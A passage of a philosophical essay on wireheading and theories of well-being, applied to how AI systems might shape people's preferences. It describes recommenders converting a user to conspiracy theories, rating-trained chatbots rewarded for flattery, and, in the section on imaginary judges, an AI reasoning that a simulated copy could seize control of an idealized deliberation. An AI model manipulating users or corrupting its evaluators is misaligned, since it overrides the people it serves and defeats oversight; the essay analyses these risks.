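Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives a simpler reason not to rely on a lack of regret. He imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. If he would never have regretted the party either, judging by lack of regret would make each evening better than the other, which is impossible. Parfit instead compares how he would have felt about each choice. If he is very glad he read *King Lear* but would have been only mildly glad he went to the party, then reading gave him the better evening.

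This removes the contradiction, but it favours the implant when applied to whole lives. Someone living the ordinary life is fairly glad of it, at 7 out of 10, whereas someone with the implant is as glad of theirs as anyone can be.

### Which of Bob's standards to use

The model that Carroll and colleagues use can make the problem with hindsight more precise, because it treats a person's standards as something that changes along with the world. Let θ(t) be the person's standards at step t, and let R(t, θ) be the score that standards θ give to what happens at that step. In a future of H steps, we can add up the scores using the standards the person has at the start, at each moment, or at the end. For Bob, over ten steps, the totals are:

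| Standards used | Formula | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Σ R(t, θ(0)) | 0 | −1,000 |
| Current | Σ R(t, θ(t)) | 0 | 800 |
| Final | Σ R(t, θ(H)) | 0 | 1,000 |

Judging each step by Bob's final standards formalizes hindsight. It favours converting Bob even more strongly than using current standards does, because the converted Bob also approves of the first step. Final standards therefore favour conversion even if the AI has only one step.

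In the four futures, initial standards correspond to approval beforehand, and current standards correspond to approval from within. Final standards give the same totals as approval from within, except that the drug's total falls from 98 to 80 if its user ends up rating every year a 2.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods resemble these rules. Training a recommender system on clicks scores each recommendation by the user's standards at the moment of clicking. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished responses is closer to using final standards, and it rewards the chatbot for winning the rater over by any means, including flattery.

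Initial standards protect Bob only if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, an AI that uses his initial standards will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will convert him again if he loses interest. Initial standards also don't always prevent an AI from changing people. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An AI that uses his initial standards will push him into poetry. Derek then comes to dislike being a poet, but the AI keeps him at it because he originally wanted it.

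Carroll and colleagues also examine five more elaborate rules:

| Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Use the standards the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those standards, and may still influence them badly |
| Maximize current satisfaction, but leave people's standards to develop as they would have without the AI | Often permits only inaction |
| Look only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
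| Use one privileged set of standards | Somebody has to choose the set, and the AI may still move the person away from it |
| Act only if every set of standards the person could come to hold favours this at least as much as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The last rule, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, would forbid the implant because the person's present standards reject it. But it would also forbid anything that even one possible future self would object to. An AI couldn't encourage a teenager to take up the violin if the teenager might later think music is a waste of time.

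All eight rules therefore either leave room for manipulation or can be too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a better formula would solve the problem, because the numbers in Bob's story also fit cases where the influence seems welcome. If −100 and +100 were a child's opinions of piano lessons before and after learning to enjoy them, many parents would want the AI to persist, so the numbers alone can't determine which standards should count. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do so.

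Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how people's preferences develop instead of maximizing any one version of those preferences. They want people to endorse that development on reflection, and they want limits on manipulation. The person in the dull life endorses their new standards, so only the limits on manipulation could exclude the procedure, and only if somebody first decided that it was manipulation.

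### A free supply of an addictive drug

People also have wishes about how their own standards will change. They may want to stay curious, or dread becoming bitter. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such wishes directly. Parfit's theory can, because it gives a special role to desires about one's life as a whole.

Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug and promising them a free supply for life. The person then wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire would become very painful if they couldn't fulfil it within an hour, but they always can. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, and the person spends the rest of each day as before.

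Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up all of a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the unfulfilled ones. Suppose an addict wakes every morning with a desire of strength 9 for an injection, and always gets one. The addict also has a wish of strength 3 not to be an addict, which goes unfulfilled every day. Over 40 years, the 14,600 injections add 131,400 points and the unfulfilled wish subtracts 43,800. A summative theory therefore implies that making this person an addict benefited them greatly, which Parfit finds implausible.

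A longer horizon makes this result worse, because every extra day adds to the total. Parfit raises a similar problem by comparing 50 superb years with an indefinitely long life that is always just worth living. If a superb year is worth 100 and a year barely worth living is worth 1, the long life has the higher total after 5,000 years. Parfit still thinks the 50 years would be better.

If we dealt with the problem of the drug by ignoring any desire that people would rather not have, we would also have to ignore the desire of people in great pain for it to stop. They would rather not have that desire, because without it they wouldn't be in pain. If we ignored it, we would have to conclude that the pain wasn't bad for them.

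Parfit's own solution is to count only global desires, those about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The person would prefer not to become an addict and, after the first injection, would prefer to be cured. The morning desires don't count separately because the person has already taken them into account when forming these preferences.

Someone who wants a life of friendship, work and contact with the world has a global desire, a desire about their life as a whole. The implant would frustrate that desire however good it felt and however long it lasted. Global desires are the most promising basis for an appeal to the long run, since they exclude wireheading even if the pleasure never collapses and nobody regrets it.

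A longer time horizon excludes wireheading only if the theory counts desires about more than experience. Parfit distinguishes Preference-Hedonism, which counts only desires about what one's conscious life is like, from the Success Theory, which counts all desires about one's own life. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Preference-Hedonism, unlike ordinary hedonism, implies that this choice made his life go better. Someone with Freud's priorities could refuse the implant if bliss would stop them thinking clearly. But if a person strongly wants not to be deceived, Preference-Hedonism implies that a deception they never discover does them no harm. The Success Theory implies that the deception does harm them, so it can explain why a perfect experience machine would be bad for them.

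Global desires also differ from person to person. Someone whose settled ambition is 40 years of bliss, and who doesn't care about friends or discoveries, gets what they want from the implant. Parfit recognizes that the Success Theory has consequences like this. He takes John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and supposes that the man could instead make great progress in applied mathematics. On the Success Theory, counting grass could still be the better life for him.

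Parfit's drug is easier to exclude than the implant because it changes only what the person wants each morning. The person still wishes not to be an addict after the injection, so their global desires before and after it agree. The procedure in the dull life changes the global desires themselves. If Parfit's injection also made people proud of a life of injections, the addict would no longer wish to be cured, and their global desires before and after the injection would conflict.

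### Attraction and compulsion

Chris Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, doubts that global desires are the right ones to count. He imagines someone who diverts a runaway trolley towards themselves to save five workers. This person prefers the outcome in which they die, but it surely isn't the best outcome for them. A summative theory can explain why, since death deprives them of all the desires they would have gone on to fulfil. But a summative theory also implies that the morning injections are good for the addict, which a global theory avoids.

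To handle both, Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the other sense, they want what genuinely attracts them and feel some enthusiasm for it. Heathwood borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man has no enthusiasm for this and gets nothing out of it. Heathwood thinks that only genuine attraction matters for well-being, so if the addict takes injections as mechanically as this man turns on radios, the injections don't benefit the addict.

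On this view, if Robert Heath's patient B-19 pressed his button because of a compulsion that held no appeal for him, the presses didn't improve his life, which is also a sensible result. But Heathwood accepts that a harmless drug with real appeal does benefit its user, even one who wishes they weren't addicted. He compares giving someone such a drug to introducing them to a food or hobby they come to love. A permanent implant would benefit its user in the same way if the bliss appealed to them, so Heathwood's view excludes wireheading only when it is a compulsion without appeal.

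Heathwood's theory also gives no special weight to long-term resolutions. He describes a smoker who gives up and spends a month resisting almost constant cravings. The smoker most wants not to smoke, in the behavioural sense, but smoking is what appeals to him. Heathwood thinks the month is bad for the smoker, although the smoker may be right to endure it for the sake of later years. If he dies of something unrelated at the end of the month, he would have been better off smoking. A sober resolution to refuse the implant could be similar. If refusing doesn't appeal to the person, keeping the resolution isn't good for them in itself.

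### Whose desires count once they change

Philosophers have usually thought that desire theories avoid the experience machine problem, because people in the machine don't get the real friends and achievements they want. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is one for desire theories too. One of their two objections closely resembles the familiar objection to hedonism, and the other concerns whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. Ben Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions whether desire theories avoid the problem.

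Suppose a woman has ten equally strong desires about her life and expects to fulfil six of them. A pill would replace them with ten equally strong desires for things that the machine is certain to provide. If her life goes well to the extent that she fulfils her desires, she seems to have a good reason to take the pill and plug into the machine.

Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, imagines a device that, without simulating anything, alters people's brains so that they want everything that actually happens. Their desires are no longer frustrated, but they have no motive to change anything and become lethargic. Someone who judges this change by the desires they had beforehand will reject it. But Forrester argues that this standard would count against almost any change in desires, because people who stop wanting something usually stop trying to get it. By this standard, children who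 want to be astronauts should never give up the idea.

Judging a change by the desires people have afterwards allows for people growing up and wanting different things. But it also gives them a reason to prefer desires that are easy to fulfil, such as wanting to take up woodworking rather than go to Mars. The easiest desires to fulfil are the ones that are already fulfilled, and the machine gives people those desires.

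Forrester considers requiring new desires to cohere with existing ones. This requirement might give people a reason not to enter the machine, but it would still imply that a life under the machine's influence went better than an ordinary life. Forrester would instead give more weight to fulfilled desires for things worth wanting, which means accepting a standard beyond people's actual desires.

In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood uses two terms from Eden Lin to describe the choice. Same World Subjectivism judges each possible life by the desires the person would have while living it, whereas Actual World Subjectivism judges every possible life by the desires the person actually has. Parfit's example of an evening with *King Lear* counts in favour of the Same World view, because on the Actual World view, which of two evenings is better can depend on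 which one the person chose.

But Heathwood also gives an example that favors the Actual World view. An eccentric billionaire offers to move someone to a new city, with new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to them. They can never return to their old work or see their family again. A complacency pill will gradually make them want everything about the new life and stop missing the old one, which was good but left some desires unfulfilled. If the pill works well enough, the new life contains more fulfilled desires, and the Same World view ranks it higher. Many people would refuse, and on the Actual World view they would be right.

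The dull life is a brand-new life of this kind, with a surgeon in place of the billionaire. The Same World view allows it. Under the Actual World view, the answer depends on whether the procedure has already happened, which is also the problem with judging changes by present values.

Heathwood defends a Same World theory. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, he considers someone who will want poetry for the rest of their life, and says that permanently giving them pushpin, a children's game, instead wouldn't make them better off. That seems right about someone who came to love poetry by reading it. But if a surgeon had installed a lifelong love of staring at a wall, the same reasoning would imply that permanently giving them poetry instead wouldn't make them better off. Some philosophers try to avoid this problem by counting only the desires people would have if they were better informed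 or more rational. Heathwood doubts that even these would be stable enough, because a fully informed person could still change their mind about what they want for its own sake.

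## Whether informed reflection excludes wireheading

People often want things that are bad for them because they lack information or haven't thought carefully. If human values are what people would want with full information and careful thought, a wirehead's enthusiasm might not count. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this kind of view idealizing subjectivism in *On the limits of idealized values*. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, they would have certain attitudes towards it after some procedure that improves their judgement.

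### An ideal adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines an improved Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, history and circumstances, can imagine any outcome vividly, and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. If Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place, he would want to drink clear liquids once he was in Lonnie's condition. Railton concludes that clear liquids are good for Lonnie, although Lonnie wants milk.

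Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want in Lonnie's place, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because their needs differ. Lonnie-Plus already has all the information and has no use for more, but Lonnie may need some badly.

The woman with the thalamic electrode was in a position like Lonnie's. An adviser who knew about the ulcer, the anxiety and the neglected family would presumably want her to leave the dial alone. An adviser would also reject the drug in the four futures, because of the 37 miserable years that follow it. But the permanent pleasure implant has no similar harms for an adviser to discover.

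Railton accepts that his account may endorse ends that other people find repulsive. He would rather call such ends morally bad or aesthetically worthless than insist that they could never be good for anyone, because he thinks that insistence might be wishful thinking. On his account, if Lonnie-Plus would want 40 years of bliss if he were in Lonnie's place, the implant would be good for Lonnie.

### Extrapolated volition

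Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes a similar standard as the goal for a very powerful AI. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

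The wish to be a different kind of person is the part most relevant to wireheading. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but rationalizes it as protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The same method would discount an addict's craving if the addict wished to be rid of it. Lonnie-Plus has better information than Lonnie, but an extrapolated Fred also has different desires.

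However, both methods have to start from somebody, and a procedure may already have altered that person. The likely verdicts on the four futures depend on who it is:

| Future | Verdict if we start from the person today | Verdict if we start from the person living that future |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | Accept | Accept |
| A drug | Reject | Reject |
| A permanent pleasure implant | Probably reject | Accept |
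| A dull life, with standards altered to welcome it | Reject | Accept |

The person in the dull life isn't missing any facts and is already the person they wish to be, so extrapolating their volition would change it little.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* deals with this by defining what is right as the result of extrapolating the mind a person has now. On this version of the theory, a pill that made them want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, just as a pill that changed how many apples they saw on a table wouldn't change the number of apples. This also judges every future by present values, so it excludes the dull life only for someone who hasn't yet had the procedure.

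### Would informed people refuse?

Even people with unaltered minds disagree about wireheading. In a 2011 online discussion, a writer who had collected every argument against it they could find was convinced by none. The writer suspected that people who claim to value things in the world are really responding to how those things make them feel. When the writer got something they wanted and felt no reward, they concluded that they had made a bad prediction, not that they valued the thing for its own sake.

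The replies varied widely. One respondent knew people who would accept permanent bliss without hesitation. This respondent expected to be content with it after receiving it, but preferred to make art for now. Others thought wireheading was as bad as death, because a person who cared about nothing else would no longer be the same person.

Another reply distinguished between the pleasure of good food and the pleasure of having knowledge, beauty or athletic skill. Its writer saw no good reason to reject an artificial version of the pleasure of food. But a thorough implant would also make people delight in knowledge and skills they didn't have, and the writer objected to that as a delusion.

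Full information would expose the delusion of someone whose implant makes them proud of imaginary achievements, so it counts against that implant. It perhaps also counts against the experience machine, whose users believe that their simulated lives are real. But simple bliss doesn't require any false beliefs, because a person with a pleasure implant can know exactly what causes it.

Railton suggests that people's desires tend to become more similar as their beliefs do, which offers some hope that fully informed people would agree. But the people in the 2011 discussion mostly disagreed about whether to want an implant, not about what it would do, so more facts might not lead them to agree.

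### An adviser who has felt the implant

Perhaps the information they lacked was what the implant feels like. Sobel (2009) says in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that idealizing someone is meant to give them an accurate impression of each option, including how it would feel. He borrows the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's phrase "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". A written description of permanent bliss surely falls short of this, so an ideal adviser may have to feel the bliss.

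But feeling the stimulation could change the adviser. Railton admits that giving people the information needed to reveal their interests may disturb the desires one is trying to measure. An implant might disturb them severely. The electrode patient kept demanding her device back, so an adviser who had used a stronger one for a week might recommend whatever would get it back.

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that no workable account could use fully informed preferences. In one of his examples, an adviser who has already experienced many possible first kisses can't experience another the way someone who has never kissed anybody would.

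Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument, describes two ways an adviser could try to sample different lives. In the serial version, the adviser remembers each life while living the next, and so doesn't experience it as the original person would. In the amnesia version, the adviser forgets each life before starting another, but may reach contradictory verdicts.

For the implant, the contradiction could be severe. Suppose an adviser living the ordinary life gives that life 7 and the implant 1, as in the four futures, and the same adviser with the implant gives the ordinary life 2 and the implant 10. The simple averages are 4.5 for the ordinary life and 5.5 for the implant. More generally, if the verdict from the ordinary life has weight w, the scores are:

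> Ordinary life: 7w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 5w
>
> Implant: w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

The ordinary life wins only if w is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. Full information about both lives doesn't determine the weight.

Gwern rejects the assumption that an adviser must never make mistakes, and lists other replies. Stephen Campbell argues that a rough ranking is good enough, because people compare ice cream flavours without perfect precision. That helps when two lives are close in value, but here the verdicts are firm and opposed. Anton Tupa thinks an adviser could judge a life without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Such an adviser could learn about bliss without wanting more of it, but a hedonist would object that they had missed the only fact that matters.

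Connie Rosati raised a different problem in 1995. An adviser who fully understands a tactless person's life has to feel some sympathy for the friends that person offends. But the tactless person may lack that sympathy, and so may not care what the adviser wants for them. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) compares this to making someone who hates chocolate order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it. Someone who dreads the implant could likewise ignore an adviser who had tried it and loved it.

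Rosati also doubts that one adviser could appreciate very different lives. Fully appreciating a life of close attention to others takes a different sort of personality from fully appreciating a life of determined insensitivity. An adviser able to do both would change so completely between the two that they would have no settled personality from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

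He also points out that her arguments apply only to *full* information. A more modest account could count what people want when they are calm and know everything they are capable of knowing. Someone who has never had an implant might then judge it without having felt it, and most would probably refuse. But this standard is very close to approval beforehand, and the truthful salesman could also persuade a calm, well-informed customer.

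### Why idealize attitudes at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who thinks attitudes make things good should want to improve those attitudes first. He compares attitudes to a watch. It makes sense to clean a watch or charge its battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct and it would never need repair. Similarly, if people's attitudes need improving, this suggests they are supposed to track something already valuable.

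One could defend idealization by saying that people's actual desires are often foolish and that idealizing them gives better answers. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because countless theories could be adjusted to give the answers philosophers want. He is less critical of those who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept of value, and Sobel notes that several leading defenders of idealization do this.

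Sobel's own answer is that an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. A woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart may not realize that they are incompatible, so the marriage she wants is different from the one she would get. Sobel compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean the person's palate between flavours and vary the order so that the person tastes each one accurately. They don't need to know in advance which flavour ought to win.

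This seems a good reason for correcting ignorance. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Jurjako (2026) still defends idealized desires over actual ones against critics in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*. But even if Sobel is right, his answer doesn't exclude the dull life. After 40 years, the person living it knows exactly what dull days are like. They want those days as they really are, so their desire passes Sobel's test better than most people's desires do.

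Sobel also says that someone with no desire for pineapple may still benefit from eating it, if they would love the taste. That is plausible, but most people would presumably love the implant once they had it. We could say pineapple suits a taste the person already has, whereas the implant or the surgeon creates a new one. This distinction depends on how someone came to want a thing, and learning more about the thing won't supply it.

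Railton can't easily supply it either. He thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie and his circumstances, and that these facts also explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. This may answer Enoch, since the adviser then has something to track. But the facts include Lonnie's tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, so an operation on Lonnie could change what is good for him. Railton leaves aside most questions about how interests change over time. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, also doubts that the analysis can achieve all its goals.

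### An AI that corrupts its imaginary judges

Demski describes a case in which an AI could corrupt an ideal judge even though the judge exists only in theory and has no physical brain to tamper with.

Suppose an AI aims to do whatever an imaginary human society would decide after deliberating under ideal conditions. The AI can't simulate the whole society, so it reasons about what the society would decide. The AI realizes that the society might work out that they are part of a thought experiment. To give better advice, the society might then simulate the real world, including an exact copy of the AI.

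The copy runs the same program in what looks like the same situation, so it will make the same choice as the real AI. Suppose the copy could also break out of its simulation and take over the society's deliberations. If the real AI decides to act this way, it can infer that its copy does too, and that the society's verdict will be whatever the copy wants. Left alone, the society might set a goal that the AI could achieve with only 60% probability. Under the copy's control, it might ask for a universe full of iron atoms, which the AI could supply with near certainty. By deciding this way, the real AI would make its own goal easier to satisfy without altering any real person.

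Demski suggests that the AI ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of the verdict and consider only their effects on the real world. The AI then gains nothing by corrupting the society. He prefers this to assuming that the society would never build copies, because an AI's safety shouldn't depend on guesses about what people would do. He offers the idea tentatively and expects some of it to be wrong.

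This remedy removes one AI's incentive to interfere, but people in an ideal society could still corrupt one another. A charismatic preacher might convert everyone to wireheading, or an irresistible television programme might leave them unable to think about anything else. So even an imaginary deliberation needs rules about which influences to allow. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include social forces that make people nicer, and says it might leave out others, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

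### Which changes of mind are legitimate

In another online discussion, a critic of the usual view of wireheading argued that nobody can consistently call human values good and the process that produces them bad. The critic said that human minds are messy and that random variation is part of how they work. If a simple error can turn someone into a wirehead, the critic argued, then many people have probably made that error already, and any extrapolation of humanity's wishes should count them equally with everyone else.

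There is no strict inconsistency here, since someone may be glad to have met their best friend through a mistake without wanting to make more mistakes. But the critic's point is harder to dismiss for extrapolation, which has to let people go on learning, arguing and influencing one another. These are parts of the same messy process, so a defender needs a reason to keep some and exclude others.

Arbital proposes to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change minds by using conditions that people would themselves endorse. Its example of something that merely changes minds is a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain of anyone who looks at it. Most people wouldn't want their extrapolated selves to be persuaded that way, and presumably they wouldn't want them to be persuaded by an electrode either.

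Yudkowsky adds a rule that distant selves should find it easier to stop something than to start it. He calls an extrapolated wish distant if the present person would struggle to understand it. For example, if people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow, he thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. Under this rule, a recommendation of universal bliss from minds that nobody today could understand would carry little weight, while a warning against it would carry much more.

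He sets a stricter rule for how people should treat one another. If someone has heard an argument and still disagrees, he thinks a friend should accept that, because people are too unreliable at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. This rule would protect someone who refuses an implant after hearing every argument for it.

Kanwal and Tran offer a fuller set of rules. They place five limits on how an AI may influence people's preferences, and two of the five seem to exclude the dull life if an AI arranges it:

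| Limit | What it requires | Does it exclude the dull life? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little lasting conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values | No, because after the procedure they all agree |
| Reflective endorsement | Little dissatisfaction when the person looks back at the end | No, because the person is delighted |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to how they would have developed under some baseline | Yes, unless the baseline includes the procedure |
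| Factual accuracy | Beliefs that shape preferences become no less accurate | No, if nobody lies |
| Open options | When the AI is unsure what a person wants, it protects their ability to shape their future | Probably, because the person will stop wanting any other future |

The limit on influence is the most precise of the two. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences a person is expected to have with the AI's influence and those expected under the baseline. The AI must satisfy two conditions:

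> Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

Here δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time, and B limits the sum of all the gaps. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but because the formula measures distance from the baseline, it also blocks slow change. An AI couldn't lower someone's standards slightly every year until they welcomed the dull life. It also couldn't help them towards an equally large moral improvement that they wouldn't have reached under the baseline.

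Much therefore depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention doesn't work for addiction, where leaving someone alone may be worse. The rule also limits only what the AI does. If a surgeon would have performed the procedure anyway, the person's preferences under the baseline already favour the dull life, and an AI that restored their old standards might exceed its budget.

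Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits reflect normative choices and aren't uniquely correct. They also don't try to derive everything from attitudes, since the well-being their AI is meant to promote includes objective dimensions of human flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. If those dimensions include friendship or knowledge, they count against the dull life even without a limit on influence.

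Someone who wants to rely on attitudes alone could look for the rules in people's attitudes towards changing their minds. Sobel describes a proposal of this kind by Rosati, which counts what people would want under conditions that they themselves find authoritative at least when they are sober and aware. Most people trust conclusions they reach after sleep and conversation more than ones they reach after brain surgery, so the proposal would exclude most wireheading. But someone might sincerely believe that people see life most clearly in moments of bliss. Their rule would then let their blissful self decide, and that self would choose the implant. Calling their rule mistaken, and not just unusual, requires some standard besides their attitudes.

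C. S. Lewis thought that only objective values could provide such a standard. In discussing Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, Carlsmith agrees that without objective values it is hard to distinguish teaching from conditioning. If a father tells his son that it is noble to die for his country, and no fact makes this true or false, he may just be shaping the boy to suit his own wishes. But Carlsmith rejects Lewis's conclusion that all such influence is tyranny. Creating a new person who will love something else doesn't violate anyone's existing wishes in the way that breaking into a woman's house while she sleeps and altering her brain to change what she loves does.

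Carlsmith points out that a rule of changing people only in ways they would endorse doesn't work for very young children, who have no settled point of view to consult. A parent who teaches a child to share can't first check whether the child is really an egoist, because there may not yet be any answer. Parents deciding whether to give a newborn a pleasure implant likewise can't ask what the child would count as a legitimate influence, so they can only use their own standards. Most parents would refuse, but parents who had lived happily with implants since birth might think it cruel to leave their baby without one.

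## Accounts of value that require more than feelings and attitudes

Parents who have had pleasure implants since birth may sincerely want one for their baby, and nothing in their feelings or attitudes counts against it. Some philosophers therefore add a requirement about what a person believes, where their standards came from, what they do, or what their life contains. More demanding requirements rule out more cases of wireheading, but they make it harder to explain why meeting them is good for someone who doesn't care about doing so.

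### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

Of these accounts, L. W. Sumner's (1996) adds the least to feelings and attitudes. He thinks a life goes well for someone if they are happy with it, provided they are informed about it and their standards are their own. Mathison (2018) examines both conditions in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*.

The effect of the information condition depends on how much the person would care about the truth. For example, a businessman might be happy because he wrongly thinks his wife loves him and his colleagues respect him. His happiness is 9 out of 10, but it would fall to 3 if he found out the truth. Sumner puts his welfare at 3 even before he finds out. Mathison points out the odd consequence that finding out doesn't make the businessman any worse off. Mathison suggests subtracting only half of that 6-point drop beforehand, which would put his welfare at 6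 before the discovery and 3 after it.

Sumner's information condition doesn't discount the happiness of someone who wouldn't mind being deceived, even on the experience machine. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism, and the information condition does leave it entirely to the person concerned whether deception matters. The condition also has no effect in the case of the permanent pleasure implant, which requires no false beliefs.

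People can't waive the autonomy condition in the same way. Sumner borrows examples from the economist Amartya Sen, including a landless labourer who has learned to take pleasure in small mercies because he can expect nothing better. Sumner doesn't take the labourer's contentment at face value, because hardship has lowered his standards. The dull life clearly fails this condition, since a procedure altered the standards by which the person judges it. The implant life may fail too, if the implant raised the person's approval from 1 to 10. But it passes if the person had always wanted bliss and chose the operation freely.

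According to Mathison, Sumner holds that when a life fails the test, the person's welfare is undefined rather than low, because nobody can consult the standards they would have had. Sumner also refuses to apply an outside standard, calling that "unacceptably patronizing and puritanical". A court that had to compensate someone who underwent the procedure against their will therefore couldn't show that they lost anything, because an undefined quantity is neither more nor less than the ordinary life's 280 points of approval. Sumner also requires a complete theory of welfare to give a person's level in any situation, and his own theory doesn't seem to do that here.

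### Discounting pleasure taken in falsehoods

Fred Feldman (2004) discusses a form of hedonism that reduces the value of pleasure taken in something false, whether or not the person would mind learning the truth. The businessman's life is then worse than he thinks, which is the answer most people want, but the view needs a rule for how much to reduce the value. Mathison contrasts the businessman with a runner who is pleased to have finished nineteenth but actually finished twentieth, and whose mistake surely matters much less. Belief in a benevolent god is a harder case. Sumner was religious as a young man, and when he lost his faith he didn't conclude that his happy years as a believer had gone badly.

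The implant still ranks first when pleasure is adjusted for truth. Someone who enjoys the fact that their implant is working takes pleasure in something true, so all 400 points of feeling count, compared with 200 for the dull life. The adjustment mainly affects the experience machine.

An account that requires pleasure to rest on true beliefs must explain why truth matters to someone who never learns it. Mathison makes this harder by considering suffering. When Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead, his grief is just as bad for him as if she really were dead. Sumner agrees that pain on the experience machine is as bad as pain off it. If false beliefs make pleasure count for less, it is strange that they don't do the same for pain.

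One explanation is that truth doesn't change the value of a feeling. The businessman may get the full value of his pleasure but lack other things that are good for him, such as love and an accurate picture of his own life. Romeo's grief would also count in full. This explanation fits both cases, but it is no longer a form of hedonism because it treats love and knowledge as good in themselves.

### Acting on one's own values

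Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, starts from what people value instead of what they enjoy. In his sense, people value something only if they care about it for its own sake, see that concern as part of who they are, let it guide what they do, and understand what the thing is. On the theory he begins with, people benefit when they knowingly realize their values through their own activity. A man in the United States who merely wishes that loggers would stop clearing the Brazilian rainforest doesn't benefit when they stop. He does benefit if he has spent years raising money for the cause and hears that it helped.

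For most people, this gives the implant a very low score, because they value friendship or useful work and would realize neither by spending 40 years in bliss while somebody else feeds them. Raibley also thinks his theory is hard to cheat, because people can't change what they really care about as easily as they can get pleasure or lower their standards until they are satisfied.

The procedure in the dull life removes that difficulty. Suppose it makes someone care deeply about keeping their days uneventful, and they succeed for 40 years. They will have realized their strongest value about 14,600 times. Raibley's reply to another objection makes this problem worse. Critics object that his theory can't count a political dissident as sacrificing herself when she goes to prison for her deepest value, because it treats realizing that value as good for her. He answers that the best choice for her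 is the one that realizes the most value over her whole life, including values she acquires later. Like Heathwood's Same World view, this answer implies that a surgeon can benefit people by giving them values that are easy to realize.

Raibley then replaces this theory with a more demanding one, for reasons unrelated to surgery. Nomy Arpaly describes a woman with anorexia who refuses a piece of cake and feels dignified about it. The woman endorses her wish to stay thin, but fulfilling it destroys the health she needs for everything else she values. Raibley therefore compares people with a model of someone who functions well over time. Such a person realizes their values and has the health, judgement and emotional stability to keep doing so. Their values fit together and change in response to experience, and they feel good when they succeed and bad when something they value is threatened.

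This version counts against both of the altered lives. Someone with a permanent implant feels a 10 whether a friend recovers or dies, so their feelings no longer help them look after anything. The person in the dull life got their values from a procedure instead of experience, and isn't led to reconsider them by four flat decades. Raibley makes a similar criticism of Daniel Haybron's fictional attorney Claudia, who prizes wealth and status and keeps pursuing them although her work leaves her anxious and mildly depressed.

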